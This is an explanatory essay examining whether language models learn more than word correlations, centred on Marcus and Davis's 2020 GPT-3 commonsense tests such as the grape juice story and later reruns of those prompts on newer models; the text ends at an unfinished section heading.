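# What unusual prompts show about whether language models learn more than surface correlations

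## How a text predictor answers a prompt, and what "more than correlations" can mean

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Some researchers think the models learn only surface correlations, meaning regularities in which words occur near which others, used without regard to what the words describe. Others think they learn much more. Much of the evidence comes from prompts unlike ordinary text, such as nonsense questions, altered puzzles and invented words. In one well-known case from August 2020, OpenAI's model GPT-3 ended a story about grape juice with "You are now dead". To judge such a case, we need to know how a model produces its reply and what learning "more than correlations" would mean.

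### Prediction, loss and temperature

Developers train a language model by running it over a huge body of text and adjusting it so that it gives more probability to the tokens that do in fact come next. The quantity they push down is the loss:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over every position in the text. The loss is in bits if the logarithms are base 2. In a made-up example, the text is "Snow melts slowly" and each word is one token. The model gives "Snow" a probability of 1/64 as the first word, "melts" 1/4 after "Snow", and "slowly" 1/2 after "Snow melts". The loss is 6 + 2 + 1 = 9 bits. If the model gave "slowly" a probability of only 1/8, the loss would be 11 bits. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the words the writer used, so predicting the writer's mistakes lowers it just as predicting true statements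 does.

To write a continuation, the program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i, then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose only three words can follow "Snow melts", and at T = 1 their probabilities are 0.5 ("slowly"), 0.4 ("quickly") and 0.1 ("upward"). At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. At T = 2 they are 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19. At T = 0 the program skips the formula and always picks the most likely word. An odd word in a single sample may therefore be one to which the model assigned a low probability, and the model then predicts every later token from text that includes that word.

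The blogger nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) argues in *larger language models may disappoint you* that training rewards a model for predicting how a text continues, even when the likely continuation is wrong. This includes predicting the errors the current writer is likely to make and reproducing them. The wording of a prompt can therefore determine whether an ability shows at all, so one failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. OpenAI researchers had reported, from a question-and-answer prompt, that small models identified every American president as George Washington. nost gave GPT-2, the smaller predecessor of GPT-3, a plain dated list of presidents and found that even small versions often had the correct next name among their ten most likely guesses. The researcher janus, replying to the post, reported a starker case in which GPT-3 was prompted to sort five integers.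 It succeeded 28% of the time from a description in plain English, 50% after ten worked examples, and 76% from a prompt laid out like Python documentation, which contained no examples.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

The GPT-3 of 2020 was a base model, meaning that its developers trained it only to predict the next token. A base model treats a question as the start of a document, which might continue with an answer but could just as well continue with more quiz questions.

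Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on sample requests with good replies and on human ratings. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that the ratings are used to train a separate reward function, which then trains the model. A reasoning model also goes through reinforcement learning in which it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Sutskever explained to Patel that the model may take thousands of steps towards a solution, a grader scores the solution, and the score becomes the training signal for every step. Today's products are instruction-tuned or reasoning models, so a result from 2020 needs to be tested again before it is applied to them.

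How deeply tuning changes a model is open to argument. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025), a blog post, argues that "underneath it all there is still a predictor", and that tuning only changes whose text it predicts, from a random person on the internet to an imaginary question-answerer. This seems right for training on sample replies, but less so for reinforcement learning, where a grader's score, rather than any existing text, determines which outputs the model should produce more often. Still, all three kinds of model answer the same way, choosing one token at a time from a table of probabilities.

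### Three hypotheses

People who argue over whether models learn "more than correlations" often run together three different claims about what training has produced:

- **A.** The model has learned which phrases follow which.
- **B.** It has learned abstract patterns, which carry over to words it has never met in that position.
- **C.** It represents the situation that the text describes, and predicts from that representation.

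A prompt that nobody has written before can partly distinguish A, B and C. An example is "Ana dropped a brass key into a teapot, carried the teapot to the garden and emptied it into the pond. The key is now in the". If only A holds, the next word should be something like "ignition" or "lock", because those words so often follow "the key is in the". If B holds as well, the model can choose a suitable noun from the story, perhaps by a pattern such as "things are in the place last mentioned", which yields "pond". Under C the answer is also "pond", because that is where the key went.

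So the right answer is evidence against A but doesn't distinguish B from C. That takes a control prompt that differs from the first only in the detail being tested. For example, Ana could set the teapot down beside the pond without emptying it. The last-place pattern still gives "pond", while a model that keeps track of the key should switch to "teapot". A more elaborate version of B could always fit both prompts, and any added later. This explanation becomes less plausible as the number of prompts grows, but behaviour alone never quite rules it out. More direct evidence for C would be a world model, an internal representation of the described situation that the model uses to make its predictions, so that changing the representation changes the predictions.

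A wrong answer is also ambiguous, for the reason nost gives. "Lock" might come from a model with no representation of where the key is, or from one that has interpreted the passage as a certain kind of joke. Different hypotheses can also be true of the same model in different domains. It could track the locations of objects well but only reproduce stock phrases about chemistry.

All three hypotheses are claims about statistical learning, so the remark that a model is "only statistics" is true under each of them and doesn't help us choose among them. Sutskever said to Patel, "it is statistics but what is statistics?" He argued that to compress the regularities in text, a model has to capture whatever in the world produces them.

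### Can form alone yield meaning?

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, in principle, learn its meaning. If that is right, experiments on whether language models learn more than surface correlations are largely unnecessary. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth. The paper defines meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. Because intents concern things outside language, a text corpus contains only the expressions and not the intents paired with them.

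Their illustration has two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who message each other over an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. It may even notice that certain words occur in similar contexts and treat them as roughly interchangeable, which is a modest form of hypothesis B. Then it cuts the cable and takes the second islander's place, and it handles small talk well. When the first islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!", because such replies used to follow similar messages. Finally, the islander writes that a bear is chasing her and that she needs a weapon and has some sticks. According to Bender and Koller, the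 octopus fails here because the task requires mapping words to real things.

Given a prompt about the bear, GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" A longer prompt, in which a survivalist gives the advice, led to five continuations that were no more useful. One recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store.

Bender and Koller make a claim about what meaning is and a prediction about behaviour, and the two have fared differently. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds their proof about meaning convincing under some mainstream definitions of the word, but adds that the proof alone predicts nothing about how models behave on tasks carried out entirely in language. Bender and Koller also predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. GPT-2 completed "Three plus five equals" with seven, six, ten and five, and once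 with no number, and they judged the problem to be beyond "any pure LM". OpenAI had announced GPT-3 in May 2020, two months before the conference where their paper appeared. The writer Gwern noted that year in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 could do arithmetic after training on next-word prediction alone. The bear example looks vulnerable in the same way, because the islander needs a paragraph of advice from the other end of the cable, and people have written a great deal about bears.

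Several papers reject the step from "no access to referents" to "no meaning". *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) locates meaning in conceptual role, the way a system's internal states relate to one another. On that view, the training data and training objective cannot settle whether a model has meaning, and one has to examine the states themselves. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's reference (the thing it stands for) and its sense (roughly, the way it presents that thing), and allows that models may carry the sense. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the numerical codes text models use for words can be mapped onto those of vision models accurately enough to retrieve visual concepts from text alone. This gives some reason to doubt that the octopus could not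 pick out a coconut if it saw one, since the text would hold more of the needed information than the story suggests. The visual codes, however, still have to come from a system trained on images.

We can test hypothesis C without settling any of this. A model might represent that the key is in the pond, and predict accordingly, even if its internal states have no link to any real key. Bender and Koller would deny that such a model understands the story, but they could still accept every experimental result in favour of C. As they state it, their argument also doesn't apply to systems trained on more than text prediction, such as on exercises that label how one passage relates to another. It therefore arguably doesn't cover instruction-tuned and reasoning models.

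### The argument from prediction loss

The opposing argument starts from the loss. Text describes a world in which ice cream melts and dead people stay dead, so a program that predicts text well enough must at some point take account of such facts. *The Scaling Hypothesis* traces this in stages, with loss measured in bits per character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Matching the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers it to about 5, learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning associations between words, such as "Washington" turning up near "Jefferson", lowers it to somewhat below 3. Hypothesis A covers all of these gains. At around 2 bits, word order and grammar begin to count, and sentences start to make sense. Gwern puts human readers at about 0.7, and a model at that stage differs from them largely in what hypothesis C covers: who is alive, who knows what, whether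 ice cream in a freezer melts or freezes.

Gwern argues that memorising saves space only at first. A table of a few thousand sums takes less room in a network than a general method of addition, but no table can hold every sum on the internet, so past some point the method is smaller and predicts better. Bender and Koller assumed something closer to training only adding more phrases when they wrote that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. Gwern's argument is a reason to expect B, and in places C, from prediction alone, but it is no guarantee. One of Gwern's own doubts is that a model might use all its capacity on surface detail and never get further.

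Some of these stages reduce the loss very little. Gwern gives the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" loses one bit, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Mistakes about who is alive add far less to the average loss because they come up so rarely. Training does push a model to track the situation a text describes, but this is a tiny part of what training optimises, so a model can reach a respectable loss with large gaps in that ability.

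nost builds an objection on this point. He breaks the enthusiasts' case into four steps:

1. More computing power and data will go on lowering the loss.
2. The loss could fall all the way to the noise that is left once every pattern in text has been accounted for.
3. A model at that floor would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. The abilities arrive early enough on the way down to matter in practice.

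nost accepts everything except the claim about timing. The first three steps describe a limit, and would be just as true if the next noticeable gain in ability took 10 times the resources or 10¹⁰⁰ times. The abilities people care about might all appear only with the last small reductions in loss. Janus answered that small gains can matter more than the average suggests. On a task of 100 tokens where any bad token ruins the result, a model that is right 90% of the time per token almost never succeeds, while one that is right 99% of the time succeeds in about 37% of attempts, and one that is right 99.9% of the time in about 90%. nost has since withdrawn some of the post. He had written that abilities almost never appear suddenly as models grow, and later added a note about preliminary results in which some did. That correction doesn't affect the objection to the fourth step, which is about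 what the argument proves about a particular model, because we can't tell from a model's loss which facts it has captured.

*The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* points out that many different accounts of what produced a text can fit it equally well. Even an ideal predictor would then have to spread its probability across them, because it could not run an experiment to rule any out. It would also write falsehoods where people tend to write them. Real models fall short of that ideal. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes them as approximations whose detail depends on the network's capacity and how well the training procedure works.

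Sutskever was more guarded in 2025 than in 2023. He still described training text to Patel as something like the whole world "as projected by people onto text", but he also said that models generalise dramatically worse than people do, and that it is very hard to understand how a model relies on its training data. A model may make a mistake simply because the data happened to support that particular point poorly.

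## The grape juice story that GPT-3 ended with "You are now dead"

In August 2020, Gary Marcus, the founder of Robust.AI, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested GPT-3 on unfinished short stories. In the best known, you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add about a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks OK. You can't smell anything because you have a bad cold, and you are very thirsty. GPT-3 continued the story by having you drink it, then added, "You are now dead."

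Grape juice is harmless, and Marcus and Davis pointed out that Ocean Spray sells cranberry and grape juice already mixed. They took the ending as one sign among several that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more", which is hypothesis A without B or C. Whether the story supports such a strong claim depends a good deal on the other stories they tested with it.

### The 157 runs

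OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access, ran the prompts for them. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 runs with a verdict on each. Summers-Stay used two settings. One was temperature 0, and the other, which he preferred for his own purposes, combined a temperature of 0.7, a "top_p" of 0.9 and a "frequency penalty" of 0.5. A top_p of 0.9 limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. The frequency penalty lowers a token's score each time it appears, which discourages repetition. Summers-Stay ran most prompts only once at each setting, so most have a single randomly sampled response.

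The authors labelled 71 continuations as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, meaning nearly right or barely possible. They rightly call these numbers "essentially meaningless". They wrote the prompts to be difficult, and before a prompt reached Summers-Stay they tried it on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. If the game continued the story reasonably, they discarded the prompt and kept no record of it, so we don't know how many they discarded. We therefore can't use the list to estimate how often GPT-3 fails at stories of this kind.

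AI Dungeon was also a poor stand-in for GPT-3. Posting for the game's makers on 2 August, nickwalton00 (2020) warned people using it to judge GPT-3 that the first output after any custom prompt came from the older GPT-2. The makers had arranged this to stop people using the game for free access to OpenAI's model. They had also trained their version further on text adventures and disabled certain tokens. Marcus and Davis don't describe how they entered their stories. If they entered each one as a custom prompt and read the first reply, they were partly selecting stories that GPT-2 got wrong.

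Of the runs with the surviving prompts, 48 of 82 at temperature 0 (59%) and 23 of 75 at Summers-Stay's settings (31%) were labeled successes. If the game had behaved just like GPT-3, nearly all of these prompts should have failed again.

One failure is enough to show that GPT-3 can fail, so this odd selection doesn't weaken the grape juice story as an example. But it does affect the general verdict that Marcus and Davis gave in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, their article in MIT Technology Review. The article includes six of the runs, all failures. In one, a guest stirs lemonade with a cigarette, which is a bad idea because "it kept falling on the floor", and the text then changes subject to the founding of a cremation association. GPT-3 produced that ending at Summers-Stay's settings. At temperature 0, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, and Marcus and Davis marked that ending a success. The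 article links to the full list, so they hid nothing, but someone who read only the article would have gotten a worse impression of GPT-3 than the list gives.

### Four things to pour into cranberry juice

The list also includes control prompts that the article leaves out, in which Marcus and Davis replaced the grape juice with each of three other liquids. They ran the grape juice version twice because they had left out the word "juice" after "cranberry" the first time.

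| Added to the cranberry juice | Ending at temperature 0 | Ending at Summers-Stay's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Bleach | "You are in the hospital now." (success) | You take two gulps, and "It tastes OK." (flawed) |
| Suntan lotion | "You are in the hospital." (success) | It tastes "kind of funny" (flawed) |
| Lubricant | "You are now in a hospital bed." (success) | "The first sip is OK." (flawed) |
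| Grape juice, with the typing error | "You are now dead." (failure) | "A few days later, you get very sick." (failure) |
| Grape juice, corrected | "You are now dead.", followed by a moral (failure) | It tastes a little funny, and the look on your brother's face makes you stop (failure) |

The two bleach stories in the table began from the same prompt and are identical up to the words "So you". One then continues "drink it" and the other "take a big gulp, then another", so the prompt can't have run past "So you". The prompts for the other versions presumably stopped there too. GPT-3 therefore wrote the drinking as well as its result. It could have had you pour the glass down the sink, but you drink in all ten runs.

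"You are now dead" could be a fluke on its own, but the comparison with the other three liquids is harder to explain as chance. If GPT-3 had worked out the ending from what the liquid does to a person, replacing bleach with grape juice should have turned a hospital stay into something mild. At temperature 0, all four stories end in harm, and the grape juice story ends worst. The order is also wrong at Summers-Stay's settings, where the bleach tastes fine and the grape juice makes you very sick, though with one or two draws per liquid that could easily be chance.

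Compared with the grape juice runs, the three successes at temperature 0 are also weak evidence that GPT-3 knows about poisons. A model that ends every version of the story in harm will get bleach right regardless of what it has learned about bleach. Marcus and Davis gave credit for the hospital endings because they scored each run on its own, but the ten runs together don't show that GPT-3 could tell a poison from a fruit juice.

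### Does "You are now dead" often follow such text?

Marcus and Davis argue in the MIT Technology Review article that GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" because that phrase "(or something like it) often follows phrases like" the ones about being unable to smell, being thirsty and drinking. They don't report how often it does. Their comparison runs also cast doubt on the explanation. At temperature 0, the sentences about the cold, the thirst and the drinking are identical whichever liquid is used, yet three of the liquids led to a hospital and one to a death. The closing phrases therefore can't account for the different endings, which came from the name of the liquid earlier in the text.

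"Bleach" surely appears near "dead" in ordinary text more often than "grape juice" does, so simple word association would predict the opposite endings, with death for the bleach drinker and something gentler for the grape juice drinker. The grape juice ending is therefore a failure of common sense and, as far as one can guess without counting, of word association as well.

The words "something like it" and "phrases like" raise a further difficulty, because the explanation is meant to show that GPT-3 learned only which phrases follow which. Quite possibly, nobody before Marcus and Davis had written those three sentences about smell, thirst and drinking in a row. If so, nothing "often follows" them, and GPT-3 must have treated them as similar to passages in different words, perhaps about travellers who drink from a strange well. A model that applies a familiar pattern to new wording has learned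 more than which phrases follow which, including at least some of what hypothesis B describes.

A search of the training text could settle part of this. OpenAI has not published the text it used for GPT-3, but some developers do publish theirs. EleutherAI has done so for its Pythia models and the Allen Institute for AI for its OLMo models, and anyone can search those collections. The test would go roughly like this:

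1. Run the juice stories on one of these models to see whether it makes the same mistake. If the drinker survives the grape juice, there is nothing to explain.
2. Write down, before searching, which phrases count as similar to the ones in the story. Otherwise it is too easy to stretch the list until it fits.
3. Find the passages in which someone drinks a doubtful liquid, and count how many end in death, in illness or in nothing much.
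4. Do the count separately for passages in which the liquid is harmless.

Suppose the search turned up 500 such passages, and 400 of them ended badly. That would seem to favour Marcus and Davis, but separating out the passages with harmless liquids could reverse the result. If the liquid was harmless in 90 of the 500, and 80 of those 90 ended well, the training text would contain the distinction between poison and juice, and the model would have failed to apply it. If the passages with harmless liquids also mostly ended badly, the model would only be repeating how people tell such stories. Counting passages can't show that particular ones caused GPT-3's ending. Testing that would require training two small models, one with those passages and one without, and comparing how they end the story.

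The way Marcus and Davis word their broader claim makes it harder to test. They say GPT-3 never works out that people drink grape juice, but allow that it may pick up "word correlations consistent with that". They could therefore attribute even a hundred GPT-3 stories in which people pour, sip and spill grape juice to such correlations. Evidence can count against "correlations, and nothing more" only if someone names something that correlations between words could not produce.

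Their list contains a decent candidate. In one story, you are on holiday in Fairfield and a hotel keeper gives you directions to a bridge. She says that if you reach Gloucester, the town with the huge stone Masonic lodge, you have gone too far. You set off, get lost in thoughts about your daughter, and look up to see a five-storey granite building with the sign "Order of the Masons: Lodge 575". At temperature 0, GPT-3 wrote that you are in Gloucester and have gone too far. At the other settings, it wrote that you realise you have walked past the bridge and turn back. Stock phrases can't produce either ending, because the link between a lodge and having gone too far exists only in this story. GPT-3 also had to connect "Masonic lodge" with a differently worded sign many sentences later. It might have done so through an abstract pattern (when a described landmark turns up, repeat what the directions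 said about it) or by keeping track of where you are. The result is consistent with both B and C, but it is difficult to explain by A alone. Marcus and Davis themselves call it one of GPT-3's more impressive successes.

Marcus and Davis are careful with some of the other successes. One prompt describes a photograph of the painters Gustav Klimt and Andy Warhol together, and gives 1918 as the year Klimt died and 1928 as the year Warhol was born. GPT-3 called the photograph a fake. Marcus and Davis warn against inferring that GPT-3 compared the two dates, and suggest systematic experiments to find out which problems of this kind it can solve. That caution seems right, but it also applies to a single failure, and they don't extend it to the grape juice story.

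### What kind of story is it?

Many people who read the article replied that GPT-3 had ended the story rather well. Before the ending, the narrator says that you added something "absentmindedly", that the drink "looks OK", and that you tried to sniff it but couldn't smell anything because of a cold. People don't usually sniff cranberry juice to check for grape juice. These details belong in a story only if something is wrong with the drink and you are about to miss the warning, so a writer continuing it would probably have you drink and then regret it. On this view, GPT-3 responded to these hints, and the grape juice was the one detail that didn't fit.

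Two details in the list support this reading. After "You are now dead", the corrected version at temperature 0 gives the moral of the story, which is to make sure you know what you are drinking, as a cautionary tale or a dry joke might end. The story is also in the second person, which Marcus and Davis say they used for many prompts because AI Dungeon favors it. Outside of instructions and advertisements, text that describes what "you" are doing now often comes from adventure games, where "You are now dead" is an ordinary last line.

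This reading might even explain why the grape juice drinker died while the bleach drinker went to hospital, since a joke ending suits a ridiculous poison better than a realistic one. But this explanation is made up after the fact, and someone could have explained the opposite outcomes just as easily.

We could test the storyteller reading by changing the hints and the liquid separately, which makes four prompts:

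- grape juice with the cold and the sniffing left in;
- grape juice without them;
- bleach with the cold and the sniffing left in;
- bleach without them.

Every juice prompt that Marcus and Davis ran contains the hints, so their results don't show whether GPT-3 follows hints alone or has also learned what the liquids do. If it has learned what they do, then without the hints its stories should still have bleach harm the drinker and grape juice leave the drinker fine. A model that has learned nothing about the liquids should give both drinkers the same outcome.

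The same reply applies to several other prompts. In one, a lawyer finds that his suit is stained and that his bathing suit is clean, stylish and French. GPT-3 sent him to court in the bathing suit, and the paper objects that no lawyer would consider this "except as a fantasy". But when a story dwells on a bathing suit, readers can reasonably expect somebody to wear it. In another, you try to drink cold soup using your eyeglasses, and at Summers-Stay's settings GPT-3 had you ask your neighbour to share his spoon. This was scored as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, but nobody drinks soup with their glasses either. It is hard to say what the correct ending to such a story would be, and the scoring assumes that it is the one most likely in real life.

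Genre doesn't explain other failures on the list. In one prompt, you put 15 trophies on a shelf, sell five and add one, and GPT-3 gave the total as 15 instead of 11. In another, there are seven people at a party, two get bored and two go out for beer, and GPT-3 wrote that only Amy and David were left, omitting George. These examples are less famous than the grape juice story, but they are better evidence that GPT-3 often failed to keep track of a situation.

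Another reply is that temperature 0 shows only one of the many ways a model might continue, which can be misleading. Suppose that after the grape juice, GPT-3 gave harmless endings a total probability of 60% and harmful endings 40%. Suppose the harmless endings began in twelve different ways, such as "It", "The" or "Delicious", each with a probability of 5%, while all the harmful ones began with "You". At temperature 0 the program picks the most likely first word, "You", so the drinker comes to harm every time, even though a harmless ending is more likely overall. For the same reason, two prompts can give the same kind of ending at temperature 0 even when the probabilities behind them are very different. GPT-3 may have assigned harm a much higher probability after bleach than after grape juice, and the comparison of the four liquids would not have revealed it.

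This is a fair objection to any conclusion drawn from one run, but there is little sign that temperature 0 caused the deadly ending. Across the whole list, GPT-3 did better at temperature 0 than at the random setting. The two grape juice draws at the random setting were also gloomy, with an illness in one and an alarmed brother in the other. Two gloomy draws in a row would still have happened 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) if 60% of the probability had been on harmless endings, so these draws don't rule that possibility out. A hundred draws for each liquid would have answered the question, but Marcus and Davis had to rely on a colleague's account and complained that the lack of access kept their sample small.

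In their MIT Technology Review article, Marcus and Davis quote a comparison that Summers-Stay sent to one of them, and it seems to be the one that fits best. He wrote that GPT-3 doesn't "care" about getting the right answer, and is more like an improv actor who never breaks character, has only read about the world in books, and fakes what he doesn't know. Marcus and Davis use the comparison to support their case, and it does support their advice not to trust GPT-3 about mixing drinks. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that GPT-3 has learned "correlations between words, and nothing more". An actor who clutches his throat after a sip of grape juice may know very well that grape juice is safe. If the comparison is apt, we can't use the role GPT-3 is playing to judge what it has learned.

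### The multiple-choice version

Marcus and Davis expected people to object that GPT-3 would get the juice problem right if it were asked differently, so they tried another prompt. It introduced a set of questions in which "some of the actions have serious consequences, while others are perfectly fine". After the grape juice story, GPT-3 had to choose whether the mixture was dangerous or safe, and it chose safe.

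Those who think GPT-3 knew about grape juice all along can point to this answer, but it is weaker than it looks. Suppose we are trying to decide between two possibilities, that GPT-3 knows the mixture is safe and that it picks an option at random. If it knows, it gives the right answer with a probability of at most 1. If it guesses, it gives the right answer with a probability of ½. So

odds of knowing to guessing after the answer ≤ 2 × odds before the answer

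Someone who thought knowledge and guessing equally likely beforehand should now put the probability of knowledge at no more than two thirds. It may be lower, because a model with a habit of picking the last option, or of calling things safe, would also have given this answer, so the answer can't distinguish knowledge from such a habit. The number of versions the authors tried before one worked also matters. If they had tried three and would have reported any success, a guesser would have had a 7/8 chance of producing at least one, and the factor by which the answer raises the odds of knowledge would fall from 2 to 8/7. Marcus and Davis describe their list as containing every test they ran, but this prompt isn't on it, and the article gives neither its settings nor the number of attempts.

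The multiple-choice prompt needed a comparison run that asked the same question about bleach, but neither the list nor the article includes one. To pass, GPT-3 would have had to call the bleach mixture dangerous and the grape juice mixture safe. Random guessing would get both right only one time in four, and a model that always says "safe" would fail. With ten liquids, half of them harmful, random guessing would get all ten right only one time in 1,024.

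Even a perfect score would not show how GPT-3 sorted the liquids, since "bleach" and "dangerous" go together in text and a model could rely on that association alone. A harder pair would keep the liquid the same and change the drinker. In one version you are badly allergic to grapes, and in the other to peanuts. The grape juice is dangerous only in the first version, but the words "badly allergic" are associated with danger in both. A model that got many pairs like this right would be combining facts from the story instead of relying on alarming words.

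The multiple-choice prompt also limited GPT-3 to two possible answers and made clear that the text was a quiz, in which the hints about a cold and a sniff no longer suggest a poisoning. We can't tell which of these two changes made the difference. Prompts that tell a model it may answer "nonsense" to absurd questions work similarly, by stating a task that GPT-3 would otherwise have to infer.

Marcus and Davis were unimpressed by the correct answer for a different reason, which is that users can't know in advance which wording will work. This is a strong argument for warning users, and none of the replies answers it. Someone who doesn't already know whether a mixture is safe can't tell whether a given wording has produced the truth or just a good story. Marcus and Davis say an optimist would take a right answer under any wording as proof that GPT-3 has the necessary knowledge and was merely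 confused by the language. They conclude instead that GPT-3 has "only the dimmest sense" of what its words mean, but this doesn't follow from the fact that its answers depend on the wording.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists routinely separate these two conclusions by distinguishing competence from performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines should do the same. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain an ability. Performance is what the system does when something prompts it to use that knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for cases like the native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the past tense of "swim". An English speaker who fails to follow a sentence in Mandarin, by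 contrast, lacks the knowledge.

A failure caused by a missing ability can look the same as one caused by something that keeps the ability from showing. Researchers can try to tell them apart by identifying a possible obstacle, removing it, and testing again. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, which could be because they know nothing about gravity or because they have poor control of their hands. When psychologists used a test that needs only their eyes, the babies stared longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests they did know something about gravity. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that the ability itself was missing.

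Firestone writes mainly about programs that classify images, and finds both outcomes there too. Some of these programs confidently label patterns of visual noise as a crossword puzzle or a bagel, but they have to pick a label from a fixed list. People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. But nine networks that learned other visual relations, such as whether two shapes touch, stayed at or near chance when they had to judge whether two shapes were the same. Firestone could find no outside limitation that explained this, and takes it as a real difference from human vision. So the distinction doesn't excuse every machine failure. Anyone who blames a failure on performance has to name the obstacle and show that the failure goes away without it.

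One of the arithmetic prompts in the 2020 tests meets this standard. In it, 38 of 60 potential jurors go home, and GPT-3 continued with a jury of 12 and a confused mix of other numbers. Marcus and Davis then noticed that the prompt ended in an extra blank space, which disrupts how GPT-3 splits text into tokens. Without the space, GPT-3 gave the correct figure of 22. Nobody found a comparable problem with the trophies prompt, so that failure still counts.

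The grape juice story lies somewhere between these two. The likely obstacle is that GPT-3 had to continue a story that hints at poison, rather than judge whether the drink was safe. When Marcus and Davis removed that obstacle with a multiple-choice version, GPT-3 didn't repeat the mistake, as we would expect if it had the knowledge. But that result is a single answer to a question with two options and no control, which is much weaker evidence than the psychologists got from the babies.

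Firestone also recommends the reverse procedure, in which people work under the machine's limitations. This would be easy to do for the juice story: give the unfinished text to a few hundred people, ask them only to continue it, and count how many have the drinker die. If a third did, GPT-3's ending would be very little evidence of what it lacks. If hardly anyone did, the storyteller reading would lose most of its appeal. Marcus and Davis judged the continuations by their own sense of what is reasonable and had no human continuations to compare them with. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do. The verdict on the eyeglasses and the borrowed spoon looks like an instance of it.

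Reliability across many situations is part of the evidence for knowledge. We say that people know grape juice is harmless partly because they act on it when they shop, when they pour a drink for a child, and when someone asks them. GPT-3 had little of this reliability in 2020, which gives some support to the objection that knowledge hardly deserves the name if it depends on the wording of the prompt. But only situations that call for the knowledge should count. A novelist can write that a character died from drinking grape juice and still know that it is harmless.

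The tests show that people could not rely on GPT-3 to keep its stories consistent with what ordinary substances do, and that its writing stayed fluent when it went wrong. They don't settle whether GPT-3 had learned that grape juice is safe to drink, because every juice story hinted at poison and the one prompt that asked about safety directly had no matching prompt about bleach for comparison. Others have since tried the same story on newer models, but those results can't show what the GPT-3 of 2020 had learned.

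## The same prompts given to later models

Giving old prompts to newer models can test the claim that failures like GPT-3's come from something that training on prediction leaves out. If that claim is right, models should keep making the same kind of mistake even as they improve. The newer models' answers can't show what the GPT-3 of 2020 knew about grape juice, though. People have given old prompts to new models several times, starting with some that Gary Marcus published in January 2020, before OpenAI announced GPT-3.

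### Fifteen old failures

Marcus had written those prompts for GPT-2. When a prompt put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 answered that there were five. It also wrote that someone who grew up in Hamburg speaks fluent English. When GPT-3 came out a few months later, at least two people tried the same problems on it and reported that it did much better. One of them rewrote some of the prompts as a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, "a very smart man" who answers correctly. As Hawking, GPT-3 correctly answered that drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle kills you, but it also answered that three plates with one cookie each hold eight cookies. It then wrote the questioner's next line, which corrected the answer to three.

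GPT-3 was still a base model then and roughly a hundred times the size of GPT-2, so this was a better test of the effect of size than any later rerun. But the prompt's wording had also changed, and telling the model that a famous physicist will answer correctly probably improves the answers.

The best-known rerun is Scott Alexander's June 2022 blog post *My Bet*. Alexander gave the newest version of GPT-3 nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed, in Marcus's exact words, and counted between five and seven correct answers, depending on how strictly they were marked. GPT-3 correctly gave the total number of trophies as three, but it answered that a water bottle that broke and lost "all the water" still held a third of a litre.

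Alexander then retried the six failures from the MIT Technology Review article and scored the model at 4.5 out of 6. The person with the cranberry juice now takes a sip to see whether grape juice ruins the taste. The hosts whose dining table is wider than the doorway take its legs off, the clothes are at the dry cleaner's, and the cigarette makes the lemonade bitter. Alexander gave half credit for the lawyer in the bathing suit, because the model's continuation treated this as inappropriate for court but then suggested excuses. He gave no credit for the story in which Penny advises against buying Jack a top because he already has one, which the model continued with "He will like a bottom."

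Alexander also disputes some of the failures. The model continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", and he points out that Americans rarely tell each other, in English, that they are fluent in English. When he reworded the prompt to ask for the person's most likely first language, the model answered English. He had to reword a prompt about keys left in a pub twice. After the first rewording, the model said the keys were "gone", and after the second it said they were on the table in the bar. He seems right about Trenton, but he reworded only the prompts the model had got wrong. Some of the prompts it got right might also have failed under a new wording, and those failures would not appear in his count.

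### Why retesting failures makes a model look better

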